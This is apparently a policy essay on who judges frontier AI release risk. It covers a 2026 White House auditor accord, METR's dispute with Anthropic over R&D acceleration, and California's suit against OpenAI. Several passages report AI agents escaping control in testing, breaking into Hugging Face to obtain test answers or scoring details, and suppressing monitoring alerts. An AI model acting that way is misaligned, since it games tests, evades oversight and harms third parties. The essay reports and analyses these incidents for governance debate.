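The accord contained no dates until 3 December, when the six companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists five commitments from the White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
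| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance |

The White House statement describes the auditors' task more vaguely than the accord does. Under the accord, they assess whether the internal controls are working. In the statement, the White House said companies will hire them "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Read literally, that could include testing the models and judging whether they are safe enough, but companies could equally treat it as shorthand for the narrower task. The contracts with the auditors will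 probably determine which task they do.

The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will check. The board committees should meet by the day those standards are due, so their first reviews may take place without an auditor's report. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined anything.

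The January compliance review also has limited independence, because each company's directors will carry it out. The companies have promised only to "aim" for January.

The accord provides no penalty for missing a deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Semafor called it "nonbinding" but said the December meeting "adds heft" to it, according to the extract in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that missed a deadline would mainly face embarrassment and annoyed officials.

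A company that copied its promise to hire an auditor into its Californian framework would, however, make that promise enforceable under SB 53.

### The order to report rogue behaviour

The Super Intelligence Force had already given companies a firmer-sounding instruction in October, telling them to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A State Department spokesman said the instruction followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

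The instruction is probably not legally binding, despite its tone. A White House task force cannot normally create duties for private companies without a statute, and Congress has not passed a general law requiring AI developers to report incidents. Officials could still pressure a company that ignored the instruction, for example through government contracts.

Even if every company complied, the instruction would change little about who judges risk. The developer would normally decide first whether a model's behaviour was "rogue", and the government would hear about it after the event. The developer in the invented case would have nothing to report, because its model only did what users asked.

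The task force may yet propose something stronger. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, rather than a technical regulator. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to consider how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess the risks to cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and biosecurity, as well as the control and accountability of models.

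### Does this amount to licensing?

The Center for American Progress argued in August that the government had already created a de facto licensing system. It accepted that no single step had done so, but argued that together the steps let the administration determine what standards models must meet, who gets early access to them and when companies may release them to the public. The think tank added that experts across the political spectrum had described the system the same way.

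Its argument is strongest for the events of June and weakest for the accord, which came after the article.

| | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 | The September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the government's request | Each company |
| On what evidence | Apparently the hacking abilities that Anthropic had announced | A preview of OpenAI's plans and the models' capabilities; any government testing is unclear | Internal monitoring and reports from auditors |
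| Under what legal authority | Export-control law | None, because it was a request | None, because it is voluntary |
| With what right of appeal | Within the department, with very limited access to the courts | None, because there was no formal decision | None needed, because the company decides |

Anthropic had few ways to challenge the controls. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules for court review of agency actions, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have given a developer much more protection by providing a hearing and court review.

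OpenAI would have found it even harder to go to court, because American courts generally review final decisions rather than requests. Its best argument might have been that the government had coerced it. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use threats of government action to suppress speech. But OpenAI would have had to prove a threat, and courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

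"Licensing" is therefore a fair description of how the GPT-5.6 launch ended, but one approval is weak evidence of a licensing system. Such a system would require approval for every covered model, and developers would know they had to apply for it. The secret framework may work that way, but outsiders cannot check. There is some evidence that the practice continued after the summer, since Hashim and colleagues wrote in December that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law.

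The accord does not disprove the claim either. It covers how companies monitor their models, while the August framework covers government review before launch. A company could be subject to both. An administration can also sincerely prefer self-regulation and still intervene when a particular model worries it.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects to the executive branch being able to act in secret and without rules from Congress, partly because that power could be misused for political ends. It wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

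Those safeguards would matter in the invented case. Suppose the developer previews its model to officials, as OpenAI did, and they ask it to wait. They may agree with the evaluator about biology graduates, worry about the margin of error, or have a different concern. Without a duty to give reasons, they could decline to say which, and the developer would then not know whether to run a larger trial, add safeguards to the model or just wait.

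## What has happened when outsiders disputed a developer's judgement?

In the disputes that became public in 2026, no AI law made a developer accept an outsider's finding. Anthropic announced that it had met one of its risk thresholds five days after METR published evidence suggesting that it had, but Anthropic gave a different reason. OpenAI rejected a watchdog's complaint that it had released a model without safeguards its own framework required. California has sued OpenAI over how it tests its models, but mainly under laws much older than SB 53.

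### METR and Anthropic

The dispute between METR and Anthropic concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If a model helps to build its successor, new models arrive sooner and everyone has less time to check each one. Anthropic's framework therefore has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

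- Anthropic observes or expects that its models' capabilities are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning on this subject in May, when it published two reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models (METR, 2026). One review assessed the report as it stood in late April, and the other allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. Even with those changes, METR thought the argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR also pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from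 surveys like the one Anthropic had used.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a public and a private version. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR read the private version, in which the company was less sure.

| Who made the estimate | How much faster |
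|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic, private report, August | Just below 2 times, probably less, but plausibly more than 2 |
| METR, from one leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 times |
| METR, its own assessment for October | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both fit a figure of 1.97, but readers of the public version would not have learned how close Anthropic was to its threshold, or that the company thought it might be over it.

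In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR disputed Anthropic's judgement about the threshold but did not argue that the company should have stopped.

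### How METR reached its own estimate

METR published a separate estimate of the speed-up on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

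Because the range is so wide, the result depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt, as in the invented case. The benchmarks make a doubling plausible but do not prove it.

The second condition is even harder for an outsider to check. METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase in speed by October, but called the estimate subjective. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate.

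According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

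Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research might help competitors speed up theirs. But Anthropic decides what to keep secret and also benefits from the secrecy, so outsiders can't tell whether a neutral reviewer would have removed as much.

In an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's later assessment drew on far more evidence and had better terms, but the public could see less of that evidence.

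### Did METR change Anthropic's position?

Anthropic changed its position within about a week. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its two documents on 5 November, and the next day Cotra concluded that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, and that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

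Anthropic's framework allows this because expecting a doubling is enough. With this wording, Anthropic also did not have to say that its August report had been wrong or that its July models had crossed the threshold. METR, by contrast, based its estimate largely on progress that had already happened.

The order of events does not show that METR caused the change. Before METR published, Anthropic had warned investors that it was close to the threshold, although by then it had presumably seen METR's findings in order to redact them. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the framework, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic may have reached the same view independently, or METR's work may have made the earlier wording hard to defend.

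No American AI law required Anthropic to give METR this access or to accept its estimate. A prosecutor would have struggled to show that the August report was misleading under SB 53, because the company's central estimate was below two and the Act has a good-faith defence.

Securities law probably influenced the November wording more strongly. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable if its filing misleads investors about something important, so Anthropic had a legal reason to describe its position accurately whatever METR found. That duty exists to protect investors, and a company can satisfy it by disclosing that it has crossed a threshold, without adding any safeguards.

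### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to reach "High" for cybersecurity, the level below Critical in OpenAI's framework. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, OpenAI said more cautiously that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but was treating it as High.

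OpenAI had therefore chosen the stricter rating when it was unsure whether the model met the threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted that judgement but argued that a High rating for cybersecurity also required safeguards against the model going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, and that the company had broken California's law by ignoring its own framework.

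OpenAI had other safeguards, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced capabilities. It replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework and that a High rating for cybersecurity did not trigger the extra safeguards by itself. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the safety report published with the model, according to Fortune.

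This resembles the dispute over "novices" in the invented case. The developer wrote an unclear promise, interpreted it in its own favour and published the interpretation when it needed to rely on it. OpenAI may well have explained honestly what it had always meant. But SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes publicly, and a clarification can be hard to distinguish from a change. Only a court could settle which this was, and the Attorney General would have to sue first.

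There appears to be no public record of the California Attorney General taking action over this release. The office does not have to answer complaints or announce every investigation, so its silence doesn't mean it agreed with OpenAI. Ten months later, nobody with authority had publicly said what the promise required.

A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked "awfully like" one that met OpenAI's definition of Critical, and asked whether the company disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project also thought the model met the definition on a plain reading. The rating mattered because OpenAI's framework requires Critical safeguards before development can continue, not only before release.

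The following month OpenAI treated Astra as possibly Critical, but SB 53 gave Calvin no right to an answer about the model in the July attack.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went much further on 16 November 2026 by suing OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. The first page does not cite SB 53.

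A violation of SB 53 might still support the unfair competition claim, because California courts let prosecutors use a breach of another statute to prove that a business practice was "unlawful". Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is the kind of conduct SB 53 penalises.

The older laws Bonta cited had a practical advantage for him. SB 53 offers only a fine, but under the older laws he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger.

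The fines could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it sued. If a judge counted 80 incidents once for each entity, the total would be $400,000, less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far larger because ChatGPT has so many users.

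### What evidence does California use?

Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

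Outsiders supplied some of the important facts. OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta cites this as evidence that the company's monitoring was poor, and adds that both third parties and OpenAI have since identified similar attacks.

METR had also investigated the July attack. Bonta's figure of about 700 attacking agents matches METR's, but he does not name METR in the opening paragraphs, where he sets out the main allegations. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, while METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Bonta may not need to settle that, because he argues that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack whatever the agents were trying to do.

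Bonta used a subpoena to get the figure of 80 incidents, but he received little detail. He complains that OpenAI handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR more than two months of access to its data and researchers. An official with legal powers may therefore learn less about a model, at least at first, than an evaluator the developer has chosen to help.

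OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. As evidence that OpenAI was being open, he pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. A developer can use outside findings to defend itself, even when they describe a serious failure.

By 26 August, almost three months before Bonta sued, OpenAI had promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. No court had ordered those changes. The lawsuit could still lead to an order that makes them binding or goes further.

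To decide the nuisance claim, a judge would have to consider whether OpenAI's testing unreasonably interfered with the public's rights, and OpenAI's own risk thresholds would not settle that. The claim would bring a judge closer to deciding what risk is acceptable than SB 53 does, but only after the agents had attacked someone.

### How far can a few cases be trusted?

All of these disputes involve OpenAI or Anthropic, perhaps partly because both companies publish a lot and outsiders can only dispute what they can see. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who has often criticised AI developers, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose. A vaguer report would have given METR less to dispute.

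These cases also leave out disputes that stayed private. The public may never hear about a dispute if the developer accepts an evaluator's warning and delays a model, or if it rejects the warning and the contract keeps the evaluator silent. Nobody can therefore use these cases to estimate how often developers listen to outsiders, or whether laws like SB 53 make them listen more often.

The Codex dispute is only one case, but it shows that a developer can publicly admit that its promise was ambiguous, keep its own interpretation and go at least ten months without a public ruling from the state. It leaves open whether the state would win if it sued.

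The cases also don't show how regulators would use their strongest powers. In none of them did an outside evaluator tell a regulator before a release that a model was too dangerous, leaving the regulator to decide whether to block it. The European Commission's possible proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic may provide better evidence of how a regulator uses its powers.

### What developers promise about independent checks

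Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks and found that OpenAI's is not unusual in making ambiguous promises. They backed each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, so most of the companies could improve a lot by copying each other.

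The gap was widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the result. A company that combined the best practices would score 75% there, but the median company scored 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The researchers concluded that mechanisms for independent oversight were largely absent.

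An outside evaluator can take a warning to the company's internal auditor, if it has one. Otherwise, the evaluator may have to persuade the same managers who want to release the model.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a record of what changed and why. The Midas Project had much the same difficulty with OpenAI's clarification.

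The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that scoring involves judgement. They scored the documents before the disputes of 2026, and Anthropic has since revised its framework.

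## Who should make the final judgement?

No single group has a convincing claim to make the final judgement. Developers know their models best, but they profit from releasing them. Governments can stop a release but may do so for political reasons, and independent assessors are scarce and unelected. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that after the Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models in June 2026, the United States still had no clear answer on who should make that decision or what evidence should trigger it. Axios thought neither companies nor governments would accept the other having sole authority.

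Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly a government tester can work, whether assessors can be independent of the companies that pay them, and how reliable evaluations are.

### The developer knows the model best

One reason to let the developer make the final judgement is that, over months of training, it has seen failed runs, earlier versions of the model and many test results that no outsider would think to request. If a new danger appears on a weekend, its engineers can restrict the model the same day, while an agency might still be waiting for an official to sign the order. Leaving the judgement to the developer also makes it clear who is responsible, whereas a company whose model an official has approved can point to that approval when something goes wrong.

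OpenAI largely takes this view. Under its blueprint, developers would "remain responsible for deployment decisions" even after a CAISI test. The company prefers several sources of expertise to "a single institutional gatekeeper". Khan criticises much of the blueprint but accepts that it is legitimate to try to prevent a single government censor from being able to block a company's release.

Other developers disagree about how much power to keep. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies.

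| Company | Who would decide on a release |
|---|---|
| Meta | The developer, with no review before release; the government would get partly trained models and technical staff during training |
| OpenAI | The developer, after a CAISI test |
| Google | The developer, which would certify its own model to a body that industry funds and government supervises |
| Anthropic | The developer, unless a government agency blocks the release |
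| Microsoft (in 2023) | A regulator, through a licence |

Meta's main argument is about speed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

But the developer has a commercial interest in reading the evidence favourably. In the invented case, the developer found a reason to leave out the biology graduates, which put its model below the threshold. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff who have worked on a launch for a year may find the argument for launching more persuasive.

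Twenty organisations and five individuals made a harsher version of this reply in a letter to the Senate on 16 September 2026, posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. The signatories, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, argue that companies have released products that endanger users and have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

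The letter is mainly about who sets the threshold and, because the signatories also want compulsory independent audits, who produces the evidence. They do not say who should decide whether a particular model meets the standard. A developer could still make that judgement under rules it did not write, much as taxpayers fill in their own returns and the tax office checks some of them.

Judging the risk also requires more than knowing the model best. A developer may know exactly how much its model helps with a pathogen but not which groups are trying to obtain one. Khan points out that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, although agencies do not yet have a workable way to use them in model tests.

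### A government can be held to account

Officials answer to elected politicians, their orders bind companies that would never volunteer, and courts can review many of their decisions. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Under the current voluntary system, an AI company can stop submitting its models whenever it likes. Sexton wants to make vetting compulsory and bar models that fail from public release.

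Officials could approve or refuse models for reasons unrelated to safety. Sexton's example is the order against Anthropic's Fable. It came after another company found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier safety evaluations. It did not follow a systematic evaluation. According to Sexton, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it very differently. The administration later lifted the restrictions on Fable without explaining why or what had made the model safe.

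Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the order to a struggle for influence among the President's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the public lost access, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. Giving the final judgement to the government therefore does not guarantee that its own experts will make it.

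Those experts have also become less independent. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November CAISI still had no permanent head, and its officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people think closer ties to the President could bring the centre more influence and money. But while its findings stay secret, the public cannot compare them with the politicians' decisions.

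Londono (2026) warns in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten constitutionally protected expression.

A law could limit officials' discretion. One option in the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk. It could act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding by the developer or an independent evaluator that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might also have to ask a court for the remedy instead of imposing it itself.

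Under such a law, officials would find it much harder to punish a company they disliked. They also could not stop a model if every evaluator had missed a danger known to the intelligence agencies. In the invented case, the agency could not act just because it disagreed with the developer about biology graduates, but it could act if the evaluator also concluded that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

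### How much can CAISI do with $15 million?

CAISI had about $15 million for 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, but none that CAISI had found.

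The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in May 2026 that CAISI needs at least $26 million a year for basic evaluations and standards, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The institute puts the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing power. Those people also have to write standards and study foreign models.

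Testing is laborious. IFP explains that evaluators must experiment with the software around a model to get its best performance. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to check, for example, whether it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was flawed.

Since CAISI no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders have little evidence of how long its tests take. As a rough guide, METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, and the EU Code's example is 20 business days. Developers release new models every few months, so a thorough test could easily take up much of the time between releases.

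Sexton concedes that government agencies can be far slower than that. In 2026, the FDA approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. To limit delays, Sexton proposes testing models throughout development, giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and making any decision to block a model temporary and reversible where possible. Meta's offer of partly trained models would also let officials start testing early. But a model may gain dangerous abilities in the last weeks of training, so somebody would still have to test the finished version.

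Groups that agree on little else support more funding for CAISI. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, the America First Policy Institute asks Congress to increase CAISI's funding and protect its mission from political turnover. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's *City Journal*, also calls for more capacity. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI says it wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

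The proposed funding for CAISI is still small. The administration requested $27 million for the next financial year, in a budget it prepared before the release of Mythos. In June, a House committee advanced a bill that would put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer reports that House rules limited the bill's funding to $20 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million. Khan expects that even with that budget, CAISI would struggle to build secure computing systems for classified work and to hire experts, whom AI companies pay much more.

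### Experts who answer to neither side

Independent assessors could have technical expertise while remaining separate from both the company and the government. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone is not enough to justify trust, because developers have good reasons to keep many details confidential and only experts can interpret them. Private auditors could read the confidential records and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. Society would then not have to depend entirely on officials being skilled and fast enough. Sexton adds that private assessors might protect decisions from White House interference.

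However, few supporters of outside testing ask for assessors to have the final say. Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator would read the developer's unredacted risk report and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's overall assessment. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it liked. Even the licensed verifiers in the July FRONTIER Act would not have to decide before a release whether to block a model.

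An assessor that made the final judgement would be a regulator without public accountability. Voters could not remove it, and a developer might have no ordinary right to appeal its decision. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to the body's standards. This would make auditors more accountable, but it would also give the government much of the authority that private auditing was meant to keep from it.

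There are also very few assessors to choose from. Khan writes that a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today". Anthropic accepts that no mature system of independent evaluation exists, but it thinks each large developer could engage at least one qualified evaluator within six months after a law is enacted.

Khan questions whether the United States needs a profession of private assessors at all. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. A government testing team could be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent of the companies, and it could work more closely with classified information. This argument is strong while the number of developers stays small, though each may have many model versions to test. It also depends on government testers being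 free from political pressure, which CAISI's recent history makes doubtful.

### Can an assessor be independent of its client?

Assessors face more pressure to be lenient with a paying client when they have only about five possible clients. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies have selected. This fairly describes most private testing, but "entirely" is too strong given the British institute's findings.

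It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign auditors to audits. A developer could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. Anthropic suggests similar measures, including a common industry fund, public ratings of evaluators, and random assignment of the best-rated ones in high-stakes cases. Brundage and colleagues add standard contract terms and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

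Not every developer wants that much distance. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Google would use established audit firms for annual audits, which would at first focus on whether a company had followed its own stated process. These firms have other clients and can afford to lose one. But they may know less about AI, and they can check a process without judging the risk.

METR's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows that an evaluator can criticise a developer it relies on for access, but also that the developer can keep the most important evidence from the public. A common fund would remove the dependence on fees, but assessors would still need a legal right of access to stop developers from withholding documents.

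Government oversight of assessors can create another kind of dependence. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the President's power to dismiss members of independent agencies, have weakened neutral technical oversight. A clearinghouse under a politically controlled agency might assign auditors fairly for years and then stop doing so after an election.

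### Are the tests reliable enough to decide a release?

Regulators have established tests for cars and medicines. A car that hits a wall under the same conditions will crumple in much the same way each time, but an AI model's score can change with the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and the evaluator's skill. A failed test is usually better evidence for blocking a model than a passed test is for clearing one, because the model probably has any dangerous ability the evaluator finds, and may have others that the evaluator didn't try hard enough to find.

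Even a fairly accurate test can block more safe models than dangerous ones if its result is binding. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that ten out of 200 models are dangerous. The test would flag nine of the dangerous models and 19 of the 190 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the models it blocked would be safe. A regulator might accept that to stop nine dangerous models, but a developer would have a good argument for a second test before the block became permanent.

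Some risks, such as loss of control, have no agreed test, and Khan says evaluators lack agreed methods even for cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear risks. A legal definition cannot solve this, because if Congress banned models with "a significant risk of loss of control", somebody would still have to decide what to measure.

Who sets the measures and definitions could matter more than who signs the approval. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would work with developers on ways to measure how much AI speeds up AI research, and developers would supply measurements. Khan warns that a neutral law would in effect leave industry in charge if it relied on benchmarks that industry had shaped. In the invented case, whoever had defined "novice" before the trial would have settled most of the dispute.

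Test results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They recommend that every finding state its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. An approval based on a test should therefore expire, or at least require a new test after a major change.

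For these reasons, current evaluations are better grounds for investigating or delaying a release than for clearing a model permanently. Their limits are no reason to prefer the developer's judgement, because developers rely on many of the same uncertain tests.

### Let the developer decide, but make mistakes expensive

If nobody can reliably judge a model in advance, the law could leave the release decision to the developer. The developer would have to explain how it responded to outside findings, and would owe damages if it carelessly released a model that harmed people. Officials would not need to predict which models were dangerous, and the people who know most about each model would have a financial reason to be careful.

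A duty to give reasons is the easiest part to introduce. Khan considers transparency requirements the most ready part of OpenAI's blueprint, because lawmakers could copy existing reports and rules. The weakness of these requirements is that the developer writes the explanation and decides what to redact. Khan suggests giving a regulator the full version in confidence and having someone settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic proposes a demanding standard, under which readers of the public report should reach a conclusion about the level of risk similar to the one they would reach with all the developer's information.

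Liability is harder to design. Khan notes that lawmakers would have to settle what counts as reasonable care, who could sue, and whether following the rules would protect a company in court. If a favourable outside evaluation gave complete protection, developers would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator, but if it were only evidence of care, they would still gain from a credible one. Anthropic would not let compliance with a federal law give any immunity under state law.

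Liability also works less well as the possible harm grows. Suppose that releasing a model six months early would earn a developer an extra $400 million but carries a 1% chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would wait. But a developer with $20 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its expected cost is $200 million and the early release looks profitable.

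Compulsory insurance could partly correct this, because an insurer would want to inspect the model before covering it and could charge more if the developer had ignored an evaluator's warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments buy only from AI companies that have explicit insurance for AI risks, and that they rule quickly on insurers' requests to exclude such risks. An insurer cannot pay unlimited damages either, so insurance would work better for a large cyberattack than for a pandemic.

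The most serious objection is that damages cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan thinks disclosure combined with liability is workable for most risks but weakest for the worst ones, since neither stops a release that an evaluator has warned against. In the invented case, victims of a biological attack might persuade a court that biology graduates counted as novices and that the developer should have waited. They could win compensation, if the developer could still pay, but the model would already have helped the attacker.
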